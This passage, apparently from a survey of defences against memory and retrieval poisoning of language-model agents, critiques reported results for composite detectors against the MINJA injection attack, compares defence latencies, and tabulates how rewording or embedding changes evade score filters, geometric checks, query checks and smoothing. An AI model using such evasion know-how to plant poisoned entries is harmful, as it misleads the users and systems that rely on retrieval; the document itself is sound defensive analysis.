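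In an appendix, Gowda attributes the composite's perfect result against MINJA to MEMSAD, because MINJA bypasses the watermark. But in the main table, MEMSAD caught only 40% of MINJA's entries. If the watermark fails, at least 53% would get past the other two checks. MEMSAD caught all of MINJA's entries in some smaller tests, but those tests can't explain the composite's score here.

The composite's false-positive rate has a similar problem. Gowda's table gives it as 0%, while the appendix allows up to 4%. But the composite rejects whatever any check flags, so its rate can't be lower than the 1% of the proactive check alone.

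The paper's main text also describes a different composite, a weighted vote without MEMSAD. The watermark has a weight of 0.50, a set of text rules 0.20 and the proactive check 0.30. The total must exceed 0.50, so an entry is caught only if the watermark and at least one other check flag it. The text rules caught 40% of MINJA's entries, so this version could have caught at most 47%. In the appendix, Gowda withdraws it in favour of the three-check rule.

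The shared-memory simulation that Gowda cites as evidence for the composite used neither version, substituting MEMSAD with κ = 1. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that a watermark works when attackers can't obtain it, but weak evidence for the combination.

Gowda also asked GPT-4o-mini to classify entries as legitimate or malicious. It made no mistakes on 20 planted and 50 benign entries per attack. The planted entries contained obvious commands, such as an instruction to override safety checks, so subtler wording could be harder to detect. With only 50 benign entries, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6%.

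### Latency

The times below come from different machines, so only large differences are informative:

| Check | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Group checks on new documents | Once per document | 0.3 ms |
| Watermark, MEMSAD and proactive check | Once per memory entry | 2.1 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini as a classifier | Once per memory entry | 1,200 ms |
| Kumar and Sahaym's detector | Every query | 6 to 12 ms |
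| RAGDefender | Every query | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Every query | 125 ms |
| RAGuard (the passage filter) | Every query | 487 ms |
| Perplexity of the retrieved documents | Every query | 503 ms |

The group checks add about 10% to the time it takes to store a document. But large collections are often spread over several servers, and a check that examines only one server's uploads misses an attacker who sends one document to each. Sharing information about uploads among servers would take extra time, which Pathak and Sharma did not measure.

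If a language model writes the answer, a fast check adds little to the total response time. In the network-attack system, the defence took roughly 5 to 35 milliseconds, while the language model took 1,866. A slow check would be more noticeable in an ordinary search engine, which does not have the language model's delay.

Published times can also depend on how often the slowest part runs. *TRIS* gives about 12 milliseconds per query for its default setting, but Kumar and Sahaym cite 16 to 19 seconds for the same system, presumably with the third layer always on.

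### The defences compared

In this table, a continuous change means a change to pixel values or an embedding. Monotone detectors are score filters, but they have a separate row because of their guarantee.

| Defence | What it inspects | Effect of a continuous change | Effect of changing words | What the defender must know | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score filters | Similarities between queries and new or retrieved documents | Can lower an averaged score while the document's match to the query improves | A few synonyms can bring an entry below the threshold | Benign scores for realistic queries, including triggered ones | Under 1 ms per memory entry |
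| Monotone detectors | A new entry's similarity to past queries | Lowers the score only if it also lowers the similarity, but the entry can stay in the results | The same as for a continuous change | Past queries that include the victim's or a very close paraphrase | Under 1 ms per memory entry |
| Geometric checks | Length, position or grouping of stored or retrieved embeddings; for GeoDetect, the input itself | May lower the score with no loss of similarity to the query | New wording can make planted passages less alike; planting only one also helps the attacker | Many benign embeddings, or a broad sample of queries | From under 1 ms to over 100 ms per query; hub scans can run separately |
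| Query checks | The query's text, the encoder's activity, or the results before and after rewriting | Text checks miss altered pixels; a query history can reveal repeated near-copies of an image | Paraphrasing can remove a trigger; natural wording can pass a perplexity filter | Typical honest queries, including short and misspelled ones | About 1 to 3 ms for the faster probe; a language-model call and often a second search for rewriting | 
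| Smoothing | The average over many noisy or partly hidden copies of an input | Can't change the top image within a proven radius, which is usually very small | Proofs cover limited changes to documents, and few results qualify | The largest change to allow, and how much noise the retriever tolerates | 50 to 1,000 copies per text; up to 100,000 per image, or about three minutes |
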